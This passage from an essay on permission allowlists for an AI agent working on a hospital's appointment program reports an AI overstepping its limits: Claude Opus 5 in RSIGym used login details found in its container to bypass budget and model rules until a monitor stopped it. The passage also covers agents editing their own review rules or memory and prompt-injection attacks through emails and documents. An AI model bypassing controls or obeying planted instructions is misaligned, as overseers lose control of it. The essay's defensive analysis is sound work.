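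Yudkowsky applied the same thinking inside the system in a list of principles for a limited AI, which he wrote as part of a work of fiction. Every part that draws a boundary should rule things in, not out. The AI should list, for example, ten members of a category, and never try to list them all. When looking for a strategy, it should stop after five minutes if it hasn't found one. The hospital's harness could enforce the five-minute limit by cutting the model off, but it can't easily tell how many possibilities the model considered.

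There are two main doubts about conservatism. *Conservative concept* acknowledges that even a simple, narrow category could contain dangerous cases, which a powerful AI might find if it searched hard enough. The hospital's list has the same problem, because the system could write harmful code in the permitted folder. Christiano raised the other doubt in his comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems. He thought that conservatism would leave an AI at a significant disadvantage against one without it, and he felt "hopeless" about relying on an AI to extend a concept like "burrito" to new cases as people intended.

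Christiano's second worry matters less for a list enforced by ordinary software. The enforcement point only has to compare one file path with another, so it doesn't have to learn what the hospital meant by "the folder of program code". A system with fewer permissions is still at a disadvantage because it may take longer or fail, but the hospital can accept that for a booking program.

### Which mistakes are safer

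An allowlist is safer than a denylist when someone forgets an entry, which is the reasoning behind the principle of fail-safe defaults. A missing allowlist entry stalls the work, so someone reports it, while a gap in a denylist can go unnoticed.

Recent security guidance for AI agents takes the same view. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes advice published in 2026 by specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They consider refusal by default at each tool call the most important design pattern for securing agents. A policy engine outside the model checks what each call would touch and what would happen if it went wrong. High-impact calls go to a person, however confident the system is. According to the article, refusal by default keeps working even if the model misbehaves or someone plants instructions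 in the text it reads.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* likewise advises builders to treat the model as untrusted, partly because it may confidently come up with harmful actions. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies published guidance that lists privilege escalation, in which a program gains permissions it should not have, among the new risks from agents (CISA, 2026).

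An allowlist is safer than a denylist only when the mistake is an omission. If someone adds an entry that is too broad, such as permission to read the whole server, the system gets access it shouldn't have and nobody complains. Denylists are dangerous because they fail in the same quiet way. So the case for allowlists depends on people forgetting entries more often than they add bad ones.

A policy can refuse by default and still work like a denylist. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example from insurance, where customers may see their own claims but only staff may see a summary of everyone's. The policy engine refuses any request that no rule permits, but the tutorial's first rule permits every logged-in user to use any tool. A second rule blocks customers from the summary. Any sensitive tool the company adds under the first rule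 will be open to customers until another rule blocks them from it.

Refusals create some of the pressure to add broad entries. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) examined what administrators did when a system wrongly refused someone access. They often granted too much, and many of these mistakes came from trying changes until one worked. The study attributed this partly to poor feedback, because many systems gave administrators too little information to work out the right fix.

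The hospital could easily make this mistake. On the second evening the system stops because it can't read the database's configuration, and the only error message is "access denied". The programmer on duty doesn't know which file the system needs, so she gives it read access to the whole server, including patient records. The system starts working again, but she has replaced a safe, noticeable error with a dangerous one that is hard to notice.

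A refusal message that named the requested file and action would prevent much of this. The enforcement point already has that information. The programmer could then check that the request makes sense and permit the system to read that one file until the three days are up.

Refusals can also do harm. If the live appointment program lost access to its database on a Monday morning, the staff couldn't book anyone in, and a refused request in an intensive care unit could be far worse. The task system works on a copy and has three days, so a refusal would at worst cause the hospital some delay.

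## Permissions over the system's own weights, instructions and memory

The eight grants cover the hospital's files, machines and staff, but not the system itself. Under the draft ban, the only test for the system was whether an act increased its ability. An allowlist instead specifies which parts of itself the system may write to. An enforcement point can usually check this by comparing a file path with a list, so nobody has to measure ability.

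### Nine parts of a system

The table lists nine parts that affect how well a system works or what it can do without being caught or stopped. *Stored skills* are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that a system loads when a task needs them. "None" means the allowlist has no entry for that part, so every request to read or change it fails.

| Part | What the system could gain by writing to it | Hospital's permission |
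|---|---|---|
| Weights | New abilities, or a different reading of every instruction | None |
| Training data | The same gains later, once someone trains on the data | None |
| Instructions | Better working methods, or looser rules | Read |
| Memory | Knowledge and advice that carry over to later runs | Write until the job ends |
| Stored skills | Reusable procedures, and sometimes the tools they name | None |
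| Tools | Faster or more accurate work | Write scripts until the job ends |
| Choice of model | A more able or less cautious model | None |
| Scoring tests | A pass without better work | Read |
| Rules that approve changes | Access to everything above | None |

The budget of 40 CPU-hours rules out training a new language model, but it doesn't protect the weights. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent adds abilities to a language model without training it. The agent writes short programs that build small groups of artificial neurons or attention heads (components that combine information from different words) and insert them into the model's existing layers. It can undo each insertion. In 54 of 55 official sessions, the finished additions left all the original weights unchanged. A cap on processor time might not prevent such a change, so the hospital should refuse the system access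 to the file that holds the weights. If the model runs on another company's machines, the system can't reach that file anyway.

Changes to weights are also the hardest to supervise. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that editing an agent's instructions changes what it is told, but editing its weights changes how it interprets them. People can compare two versions of an instruction file and restore the older one. They can also read an agent's notes, but can't easily tell how strongly each note will affect its behaviour. They mostly have to test the agent to find out what a change to its weights did.

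Tallam turns these differences into a rough score for how hard a part is to govern:

*g* = *mc*(1 − *r*) / (*v* + 0.05)

Here *m* is how often the part changes, *c* is how strongly it affects later behaviour, *r* is how easily people can reverse a change, and *v* is how easily they can see it. Each runs from 0 to 1. With Tallam's illustrative values, which are guesses, instructions score 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. This order is awkward for the hospital because its system most needs to write notes to memory, which scores far worse than instructions.

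### Four more grants

The hospital adds four entries to its list.

| Grant | Resource | Permitted action | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Scripts folder | Write, run | Harness deletes it at the end; running counts towards grant 7 |
| 10 | Notes folder | Read, write | Harness deletes it at the end |
| 11 | The system's own instructions | Read | |
| 12 | Scoring tests | Read | |

The system may now write the helper script that times database queries. Permission to run scripts also lets it train the small model that predicts slow queries, if the training fits within the 40 CPU-hours. The scripts need the same limits as the system, or the system could use one to open the patient records.

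The system may keep notes from one run to the next until the three days are up. It may read its instructions but not edit them. It can't change the tests, because grant 12 covers only reading and grant 2 covers only the program code folder.

Permission to write notes brings back a problem with the ban, because the system can put advice in its notes that it can't put in its instructions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives an example in which such a change would be welcome. An agent has a note telling it to retry with a shorter plan. After several failures caused by missing consent, the agent rewrites the note to say that it should ask for confirmation before acting on external accounts, which turns a tip into a safety rule. An agent could just as easily turn a safety rule into a tip, and at the enforcement point both changes would be the same permitted write to the same file. The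 survey recommends that agents record where each memory came from and how to restore its earlier version.

Tallam ran a small experiment on restoring an agent's instructions without resetting its memory. The agent started with instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced them with instructions to be brief and decisive, and let the agent build up memories from requests that rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original instructions. A second model scored how strongly the agent's answers to five difficult tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment, showed the brief, decisive style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained because of the memories.

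The experiment used five tasks, one family of models and another model as judge, so the exact fraction means little. But it shows why the hospital should delete the notes as well as protect the instructions. Deleting the notes makes changes to them about as easy to reverse as changes to an instruction file. If *r* for memory rises from Tallam's 0.35 to the 0.95 given to instructions, the memory score falls from 0.61 to about 0.05. The notes can still mislead the system during the three days, and deleting them doesn't undo the code it wrote in that time. If an engineer finds a note worth keeping, she can copy it into the instructions herself.

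Letting the system read the tests carries a different risk, because it could write code that is fast only for the appointments in them. But it needs to see some tests to know what the program must still do once it is faster. The agent in *Don't Train It, Write It* sees a set of practice examples, and file permissions keep it from opening the final test. The hospital could similarly keep a few tests where the system can't read them and run them after the system has finished.

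### Opening some parts and locking others

Researchers already use permissions like these to decide which kinds of improvement an AI may attempt. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment in which a *research agent* tries to improve a separate *target system*, made up of a model and its harness. The agent works in a small container without the hardware for training models, and it has to send requests to five services that train models, run them, provide stronger models to generate training data, score the target, and supply temporary machines for other work. A separate authorisation service checks every request against the run's permissions and remaining budget.

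Researchers can grant or withdraw a whole service. Within a service, they can leave a setting open, limit it to certain values or fix it. These choices define three kinds of experiment:

- *Harness only:* the agent has no access to training or to the stronger models, so the target's weights can't change.
- *Data only:* the agent may train the target on data it designs, but the training settings and harness are fixed.
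- *Joint:* the agent may change the data, the training settings and the harness, and only the starting model is fixed.

In the joint experiments, six research agents each worked on five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), with $500 to spend on services per benchmark. The target improved in 29 of the 30 runs. Meng and colleagues measured improvement as the share of the gap to a perfect score that the agent closed. For example, Claude Opus 5 raised the target's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, from 17.67 to 50.33 per cent, closing about 40 per cent of the 82.33-point gap. Across the five benchmarks it closed 48 per cent of the gap on average, the most of the six agents.

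With only the training data open, Opus 5's target succeeded in 6 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and in 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line. With only the harness open, scores rose by about 17 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 12 on Terminal-Bench. The harness experiments started from a different model, so the results don't show that harness changes help more than data changes. But they do show that a target can improve a great deal while its weights stay locked, and a ban that covered only weights would have allowed all of that improvement.

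Each result comes from a single run, and the agents saw the test tasks while they worked. The experiments also didn't test whether an improved target was better at making further improvements, which recursive self-improvement would require. In a separate run, the model Qwen3.8-27B served as both the research agent and the starting point for the target. Its official score on a set of office, science and finance tasks fell from 0.5666 to 0.5626.

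In a run without internet access, the agent tried to route a scoring job through its own temporary machine to record the requests, and the network rules blocked it. The permissions failed in a joint run, where Opus 5 found the login details for its own model in its container and used them to send requests to about 14 models, bypassing both the budget and the rule about which model it could learn from. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run after 15 successful requests worth about $0.06.

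The authorisation service could not block those requests because they never passed through it. The hospital should therefore check which passwords and keys its harness leaves where the system can read them. With a key to the model provider, the system could use more computing than grant 7 allows or switch to another model.

A system that can rewrite much of itself may still have parts it can't change. The system in *Hyperagents* (2026) can change its prompts, tools, memory and even the agent that designs its improvements. It can't change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model or the number of rounds it gets. In all but one experiment, it also can't change how it chooses which earlier version to build on. The paper limits the system for safety, to prevent it from gaming its evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. The hospital also has reason to lock its tests, although it wants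 a faster program rather than a better agent.

### Proposing a skill and gaining a tool

A system can also be allowed to propose a change but not to make it. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that can improve only the profile, memory and set of skills it stores for each user. Its model weights, its tools' code and the procedure that proposes improvements all stay fixed, so the team does not claim that the system improves itself recursively.

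The assistant can add to its memory directly, but it can only read skills and propose changes to them. The server stores each proposal and shows the user every file the proposal would write. If the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy, so the assistant can't show one version and install another. The server refuses an update if the skill has changed since the proposal, and it keeps one earlier version so the user can undo the change. In an earlier open-source release, only the user interface enforced the confirmation step.

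The developers wrote 55 tests of this process, and the released version passes all of them. The tests check that the rules work as designed, but not whether users notice a bad proposal. The developers also report that GPT-5.2 scored about 28 per cent higher with EvoAgent than without it. They measured this on an earlier version, with the same model as judge, so the result doesn't show how the controls affect performance.

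The hospital could use the same arrangement if it wants the system to request approval for changes to its instructions instead of being refused. It would let the system propose edits and leave the write permission with an engineer. As with approvals under the Beijing red line, this protects the hospital only if the engineer reads each edit before approving it.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes stricter rules. An agent can't change a skill it has loaded unless a person approves. A log records every decision, including refusals, with fingerprints of the skill before and after the proposed change. If the person approves, someone must verify the new version before the next session. Without these rules, an agent could load a verified skill, rewrite it and keep using it as "verified".

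Skills need this much care because they can do more than give advice. In EvoAgent, a skill can name installed plug-ins, which become available to the assistant when it loads the skill. Zhang and colleagues point out that a skill can't add a new tool or change the model, but it does affect which existing tools are available. Permission to write skills is therefore partly permission to choose which tools the assistant can use.

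*Agent libOS*, by a different Zhang (2026), addresses this by separating what an agent can ask for from what it can affect. Agent libOS is software that sits between an agent and the files, programs and services it uses. An agent running on it can load skills, write new tools, start other agents and save its state, but none of these gives it new rights over anything that already exists. To open a file, it still needs a capability for that file, whether the request comes from a built-in tool or one the agent wrote itself. Human approval can't replace a missing capability. The request must also fit the current task's limits and budget, and pass a policy check or get human approval if the rules require it.

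The hospital's system could therefore write a script for searching patient records, but the script would fail to open them, however well written it was. The main exception in Agent libOS is that an agent can receive a capability for a data object it creates, much as the hospital's system can edit a script it has just written.

In Zhang's tests, all 33 tasks finished safely, with no unauthorised effects in 119 cases and no wrongful refusals in 119 cases. A separate test with a real model found no safety failures in 12 workflow runs. These are the developer's own tests, and Zhang presents the results as describing one setup, not as general rates. Zhang also does not claim that the software can fully confine any code an agent might write. The hospital would still need the operating system to stop a script from bypassing the checks.

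### The choice of model and the rules for approval

A system that switches models runs on different weights without altering any. It is unclear whether the draft ban would cover this, but the hospital's list does not allow it because the list includes no permission to change the model setting.

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and program code, then uses the new version for later work. Its developers treat the choice of model as a safety matter because an agent that can choose its model can find one that is more able or refuses less. Switching models can also make the agent easier to mislead and multiply its costs, while users see the same interface. The developers therefore treat a change of model as a configuration change that leaves a record for auditors, not as an everyday choice for the agent.

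They also count tests, review rules and recovery procedures among the parts whose changes affect security. An agent that can edit the review rules can make every later change easier to approve. Ouroboros handles this with three modes, which only the owner selects:

| Mode | What the agent may change in its own code |
|---|---|
| Light | Nothing |
| Advanced | Ordinary files, but not the files that govern it |
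| Pro | Both, subject to review |

In the advanced and pro modes, a panel of language models reviews each change before it takes effect. The software compares the change before and after the review, so the agent can't alter it during the review. The spending limit and the emergency stop are outside the part the agent can edit.

One copy of Ouroboros, called Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. It had made 1,085 changes to itself, and reviewers had recently blocked 63.5 per cent of its attempts. The review is therefore more than a formality, but the block rate doesn't measure how many harmful changes got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues studied only this one long-running copy, and they warn that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots.

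The hospital's system doesn't need to change the grants or the software that enforces them, so the list has no entry for either. A mistake here would be worse than one anywhere else in the nine-part table, because a system that could edit the grants could give itself all the other permissions.

### Protecting the files

A "read" entry is only as reliable as the mechanism that stops the system from writing. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an ordinary operating system can prevent such writes by agents that run on a user's own computer. These agents keep their instructions, memory and settings in files, and they have to update some of those files as they work. A misled agent may therefore damage the files using permissions it legitimately holds. The paper defines 23 kinds of tampering with these files and compares them with normal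 updates in four kinds of work: coding, knowledge work, operations and general assistance.

In the first version of the study, published in July 2026, Chen and colleagues locked the instruction and settings files, watched the memory files for changes unusual for the agent's work, and made regular backups. They reported that this combination worked on most of the 23 kinds of tampering, but not on a small group of changes that looked exactly like normal operating system updates.

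The revised version is more cautious. File locks either left another way to change the files or also blocked legitimate updates. Monitoring that caught many kinds of tampering also flagged a lot of normal activity, while more selective monitoring missed some of the tampering. Adjusting the monitoring to the agent's type of work helped only modestly. Backups stored out of the agent's reach restored every damaged file in the tests, but someone still had to know which backup was made before the damage.

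Both versions found that a harmful update and a helpful one can come from the same program, affect the same file and use the same operation. The operating system can record and block either one, but the general-purpose checks in the study could not distinguish them.

This problem arises only for files that the agent needs to change. The hospital's system doesn't need to change its instructions during the three days, so locking them blocks nothing useful. The lock has to prevent the system from deleting or replacing the file as well as editing it. The notes do have this problem, because the system needs to write them and nobody can list in advance which notes will be harmful. Chen and colleagues also assumed that the defences run under a separate account that the agent can't modify. The hospital needs the same separation for its enforcement point, its grants and any backups.

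### A more exact ban or an alternative?

A precise ban on self-improvement might include many of the same entries. The hospital's system can't write to its weights, instructions, model setting, tests or approval rules, so the list works as a ban for those parts. It is stricter than the draft in one way, because it blocks every edit to the instructions, even those that wouldn't make the system more capable.

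The allowlist can replace the draft ban for notes and scripts. The ban would forbid any useful notes, but the allowlist lets the system improve at its job by keeping notes and scripts in two folders, which the harness deletes after three days. RSIGym goes further by using permissions to allow one kind of improvement at a time.

The list also permits some increases in ability that the draft ban would forbid. Suppose the notes gradually make the system better at something the hospital never asked for, such as persuading engineers to approve its requests. Under the list, each of those notes would be a permitted write.

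## Granting no more than the task needs

The hospital's list now has 12 grants, each included for a reason, but nobody can tell whether the list fits the job until the system tries to do it.

Suppose the system finishes on the third day and an engineer reads the log. The system used nine of its grants. It never kept notes, ran scripts of its own or read the scoring tests. It also made two requests that the job required but the enforcement point refused, so the engineer had to step in. One was to read the database's configuration. The other was to add an index, which speeds up searches, to the copy of the appointments database. Grant 6 only lets the system read that copy.

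The system used nine of its 12 permissions, so three (25 per cent) were surplus. The job needed 11 permissions, and the system lacked two of them (18 per cent).

The hospital could bring the rate of missing permissions to zero by permitting everything on the server, or the rate of surplus permissions to zero by permitting nothing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

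Counting grants is also a crude measure. An unused permission to keep notes does the hospital almost no harm, and grant 1 counts as fully used even if the system read only four of the thousands of files in the repository.

### Two lists can both be the smallest

A task may have several smallest sufficient lists of grants, although least privilege assumes it has only one. Let *T* be the set of operations that the task requires, and *A*(*F*) the set of operations that a list *F* permits. The list is sufficient if *A*(*F*) contains everything in *T*. One list is smaller than another if the other permits everything it does and more. Two lists can each permit something the other does not, and then neither is smaller.

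*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A program that needs to read a project's details can use either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other is Google's read-only permission, but it covers 565 operations in 27 services.

Xu checked how often a task has no single smallest list of permissions, using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and tasks made by grouping related operations. This happened in between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, and in 3.2 per cent of those for Google. These rates don't measure how often working agents run into the problem.

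A risk score doesn't always show which permission grants less access. Microsoft grades its permissions from 1 to 4. Either of two permissions is enough for one of Xu's tasks, and both have grade 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where programs send requests) and the other reaches 11. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

The hospital could face the same choice if the system had to see how the live program behaves on a busy morning. The engineer could let the system read the monitoring data for every program in the hospital, or give it an administrator account for the appointment program alone. She would have to decide whether she worries more about leaked data or a broken appointment program.

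### One model, many programs

Developers often choose the wrong permissions even for ordinary apps, whose code a reviewer can check. For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt and colleagues built a tool that compared the system functions an app calls with the permissions it requests. About a third of the 940 apps they examined requested permissions they didn't need. The evidence suggested that many developers were trying to request only what they needed, and that poor documentation misled them.

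A language model makes it even harder to choose which permissions to grant. The hospital's model could also book flights or search a network for weak passwords, depending on the text it receives. As Christodorescu and colleagues put it, an agent in effect writes many programs on the fly. Studying the model might show what it could do, but not which permissions this job will need.

What a task needs can also change partway through. In Christodorescu and colleagues' GitLab example, an agent asked to summarise an issue may find that the issue depends on another one and sensibly decide to summarise both. An attacker can change the agent's plan in the same way, by planting instructions in the text of the issue (*prompt injection*). Telling a legitimate change from an attack depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

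Whether a tool is safe to grant depends on the request. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action by the same stored skill can be legitimate for one request and unnecessary for another. For example, an agent summarising risky code changes for a local report has no reason to send anything externally.

### A list written before the run

A developer can write the list in advance. *AgentCap* (2026) uses policies written this way in its tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. The policies match each tool to an action, a resource and the tasks that may call for it. Its developers wrote them from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and froze them before testing.

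An attacker's text can't alter a frozen list, and the hospital's staff can read the list before the system starts. But the developer has to know the tasks in advance. If the same agent does many jobs, a fixed list has to cover every job, so it will be too broad for most of them.

Companies often skip writing a list and give an agent the same access as the employee who uses it. Rudolf Rojas, an official at the US Department of Agriculture, argued against this at a conference in October. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said (MeriTalk, 2026).

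*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) provides a way to compare permission lists for a role with permission lists for a task. Its dataset contains 600 requests that a language model wrote for employees in six departments of an invented company. In a separate step, the model labelled each request with the fewest permissions the request needed, chosen from a set of 15 that includes reading a database and sending external email.

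Noyan had also written a list for each department of every permission its agents could ever hold. In the first version, the requests needed a permission missing from the department's list 46 times, though each of those requests described plausible work. Only 3 of these conflicts remained after Noyan revised the lists and the company policy. Inventing sample requests is therefore an easy way to test a list, and the hospital could test its 12 grants the same way.

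Even the labels are uncertain. An expert independently labelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model on at least one permission in 20 of them. A review found that the expert was wrong in 10 of these cases and the model in 8, while 2 were unclear. Against the corrected labels, the model granted too much at a rate of 0.2 per cent and too little at a rate of 4.4 per cent. These rates measure labelling errors on a small sample checked by one person, so they are weak evidence of how a working system would perform.

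### Predicting the list from the request

The next step is to have a model read each request and predict the permissions it needs, with ordinary software keeping the result within the department's list. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The paper counts two kinds of task: *over-granted* tasks, which get at least one permission they don't need, and *under-granted* tasks, which lack at least one they do need.

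At one setting, the small model over-granted 23 per cent of tasks and under-granted 21 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, over-granted 42 per cent and under-granted 11 per cent. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must under-grant fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and meet a precision standard for its grants. No setting of either model met both conditions.

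Noyan also measured how much risk each method removed, counting the riskiest permissions three times as heavily as the safest. Compared with granting all 15 permissions to every task, the departments' lists alone removed 27.9 per cent of the risk. Adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4 per cent, at a setting that left 23 per cent of tasks without a permission they needed. The 84.4 per cent somewhat overstates the benefit because it counts every permission removed, including those the tasks needed.

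A quarter of the excess grants were for permission to read databases, and Noyan proposes splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. The hospital has already done this by granting access only to the copy with invented patients. Noyan also simulated using a fixed allowlist for external email instead of the model's guess, which reduced the share of under-granted tasks from 21 to 18 per cent and made the grants more precise.

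A prediction based only on the request can't account for what the agent discovers later. An agent investigating a fault may at first need only to read the report, then find that it must also read the code, and then that it must run a program to reproduce the fault. Noyan concedes that the software must then either break the work or grant too much at the start.

### Asking during the run

The agent could start with a short list and ask a person for more when it gets stuck. The person then responds to an actual need instead of guessing in advance, which would have caught both missing permissions in the hospital's example. But a request made overnight stalls the work until someone answers, and people tend to say yes. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of its prompts.

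One compromise is to list in advance the extra permissions an agent may request. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes Portico, software that does this for coding agents and withdraws each extra permission when the step that needed it is finished. In the paper's example, an agent changes a time limit in one code file and has to update a second file to match. It gets access to the second file for that step only, and a request for unrelated packaging notes fails.

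The hospital could put two permissions on a reserve list like this, one to read the database's configuration and one to add an index. The system could then get either one without waking the engineer, but could not give itself any others. Someone would still have to think of both beforehand, although putting a permission on the list is less risky than granting it for all three days.

### A model proposes and fixed code decides

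*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) combines predicting permissions before the run with requesting them during it. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Each rule in the policy names a tool and limits its arguments, and calls that match no rule fail. Fixed code uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy permits nothing that the current one refuses, it takes effect at once. Otherwise someone has to approve it.

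For example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding the tools for reading messages and posting to Slack, which needs approval because it widens the policy. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model limits posting to that name, which needs no approval. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

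Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Only 6 per cent of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

In those tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Refusing every expansion stopped more attacks, and careful human review stopped every attack on AgentDojo. The comparison also supports writing grants in detail, because a simpler defence that allowed or removed whole tools without checking their arguments resulted in fewer completed ordinary tasks and more successful attacks.

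On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions much like those of the real ones. On AgentDojo, the policies always permitted non-sensitive read-only tools, so the figures don't show how much unneeded read access the agents had. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that planted text may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this from happening silently, unless the approver accepts everything.

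A subtler attack changes where a tool's output goes without changing the tool. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two documents and report a problem in a named code repository. Hidden text in one document names a different repository. The agent has permission to report problems, so the tool itself looks fine.

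IntentCap gives each part of a grant one permitted source. The repository name must come from the user's words, and the contents of the tables may come from the documents. A language model proposes a short-lived grant, and a fixed checker traces each part back to its source before any action runs. The grant for reporting a problem expires after one use.

IntentCap accepted none of the unsafe actions among 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from four existing benchmarks, and it permitted all 3,813 ordinary actions in a test of usefulness. When Zheng and colleagues merged the four kinds of source into one, the checker accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events that it should have refused. But they replayed recorded events and didn't let attackers adapt to the system, and they left measuring the success of complete attacks to future work. The hospital could apply the same idea by letting comments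 in the code influence how the system rewrites a query, but not which database it connects to.

### Showing only the next tool

Agents often choose a broader tool even when a narrower one would do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 situations, in which 6 of the agents did this more than 30 per cent of the time. One response is to hide the broader tool until the task needs it.

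In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) give each tool a description of what it needs and what it produces. Software then finds a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the agent only the next one. A risky tool, such as one that sends email, also needs an authorisation that only trusted steps can supply, such as a confirmed recipient.

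The software scores each route as its number of steps plus λ times its total risk, and picks the route with the lowest score. An ordinary step has a risk of 0, a reversible change 1 and a step such as sending or deleting 4. Suppose a one-step shortcut uses a tool with a risk of 4, and a safe route takes five ordinary steps. With λ at 0.5, the shortcut scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the safe route scores 5. The software picks the shortcut but hides the tool it requires because the authorisation is missing, and the task stalls. With λ at 2, the shortcut scores 9, so the software picks the safe route, which still scores 5.

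The table shows the results on their benchmark, where a simulated agent follows every planted instruction for which it can see the tool.

| What the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26 | 100% | 100% |
| The 10 tools that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
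| The same with authorisation, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| The same with authorisation, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

Seven real language models showed the same pattern. Planted instructions succeeded in 25 per cent of tests without the authorisation check and in none with it at λ = 2, but the figure returned to 25 per cent if an attacker could forge the authorisation. At λ = 0.5, half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the benchmark themselves, and the 25 per cent simply matches the share of test tasks (20 of 80) that they built around a risky shortcut.

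The method suits an agent with a fixed set of tools that someone can describe. It suits the hospital's system less well, because grant 9 lets the system write scripts, and nobody can describe in advance what each script will need or produce.

### Learning from past runs

The hospital could also base its list on a log. If it sped up a second program next month, the log from the first job would show that the system never used three of its permissions and lacked two it needed. *AgentBetta* (2026) describes an agent whose controller uses past runs to choose its starting permissions and can reduce them later. The controller can't exceed a limit set by outside policy, regardless of past runs. The paper's tests don't show that the method makes agents safer, since the same enforcement software blocked forbidden actions for every agent in the comparison.

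Noyan's design for enterprise agents can collect such a record without blocking anyone's work. In an observe-only mode, the agent keeps all the permissions of its role, and the software logs each call that the stricter rules would have refused. This mode doesn't prevent harm, so the hospital should try it only on the copy with invented patients.

A log records what an agent did, which may be more than the job needed. If the agent read the whole repository unnecessarily, an allowlist based on its log would let the next agent do the same. A log may also omit rare needs, such as a repair that comes up once a year.

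### Hard and vague tasks

All of these methods fit the list to the task, so a broad task gets a broad list. Suppose the hospital asked the system to "reduce waiting times". The system might need access to the staff rotas and real patient records, and permission to message patients and move their appointments. Every one of these grants could be necessary, and both error rates could be zero, but the system could still disrupt the whole hospital.

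Vague wording also makes the errors more common. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reviews a test in which ten leading models often took more privilege than they needed. Errors rose when requests were incomplete or poorly defined, or when their wording stressed convenience. A model that fills the gaps in a vague request also partly decides how much permission it gets.

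*Beyond OAuth* (2026) takes a stricter approach. Its system, PAuth, works out the permitted operations from the wording of the task and asks the user about any call the wording does not cover. The paper's benchmark includes vague requests and more exact versions of them, and PAuth should stop to ask about the vague ones. "Cut the response time to 2 seconds, working on this copy" leaves much less to interpret than "make booking better".

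A hard task can need a long allowlist even when the task is worded exactly. If the delay came from the database software rather than one bad query, the system might have to rewrite that software, run it and test it at length. The system may have to try more methods on a harder job, so the hospital can rule out fewer beforehand without risking failure.

Some tasks require making an AI system more capable. In the joint experiments with RSIGym, the agents' job was to improve another AI system, so they needed services that could train it. An allowlist limited to what that job required would still permit the improvement that a ban is meant to prevent.

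The hospital therefore has to decide which permissions no job may have by default, as well as which ones each job needs. It could require a named doctor or manager to approve any use of real patient records, even for a job that clearly needs them.

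## Passing permissions to subagents and helper programs

The hospital's list so far covers one program, but that program relies on others. It runs the tests and the profiler, and it might use a second AI to search the code. A helper often has permissions that the program using it lacks. In the hospital's access matrix, for example, the test runner can write to the test records, but the task system can only read them. So the hospital has to decide whose permissions apply when one program acts for another.

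An access control list grants access based on identity. When a helper program makes a request, the computer checks the helper's permissions, no matter who the helper is working for.

### The confused deputy

The standard example of what can go wrong comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), calls it a "nearly true story":

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output.
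2. Engineers changed the compiler to collect usage statistics in another file in SYSX. To make this work, they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were also in SYSX.
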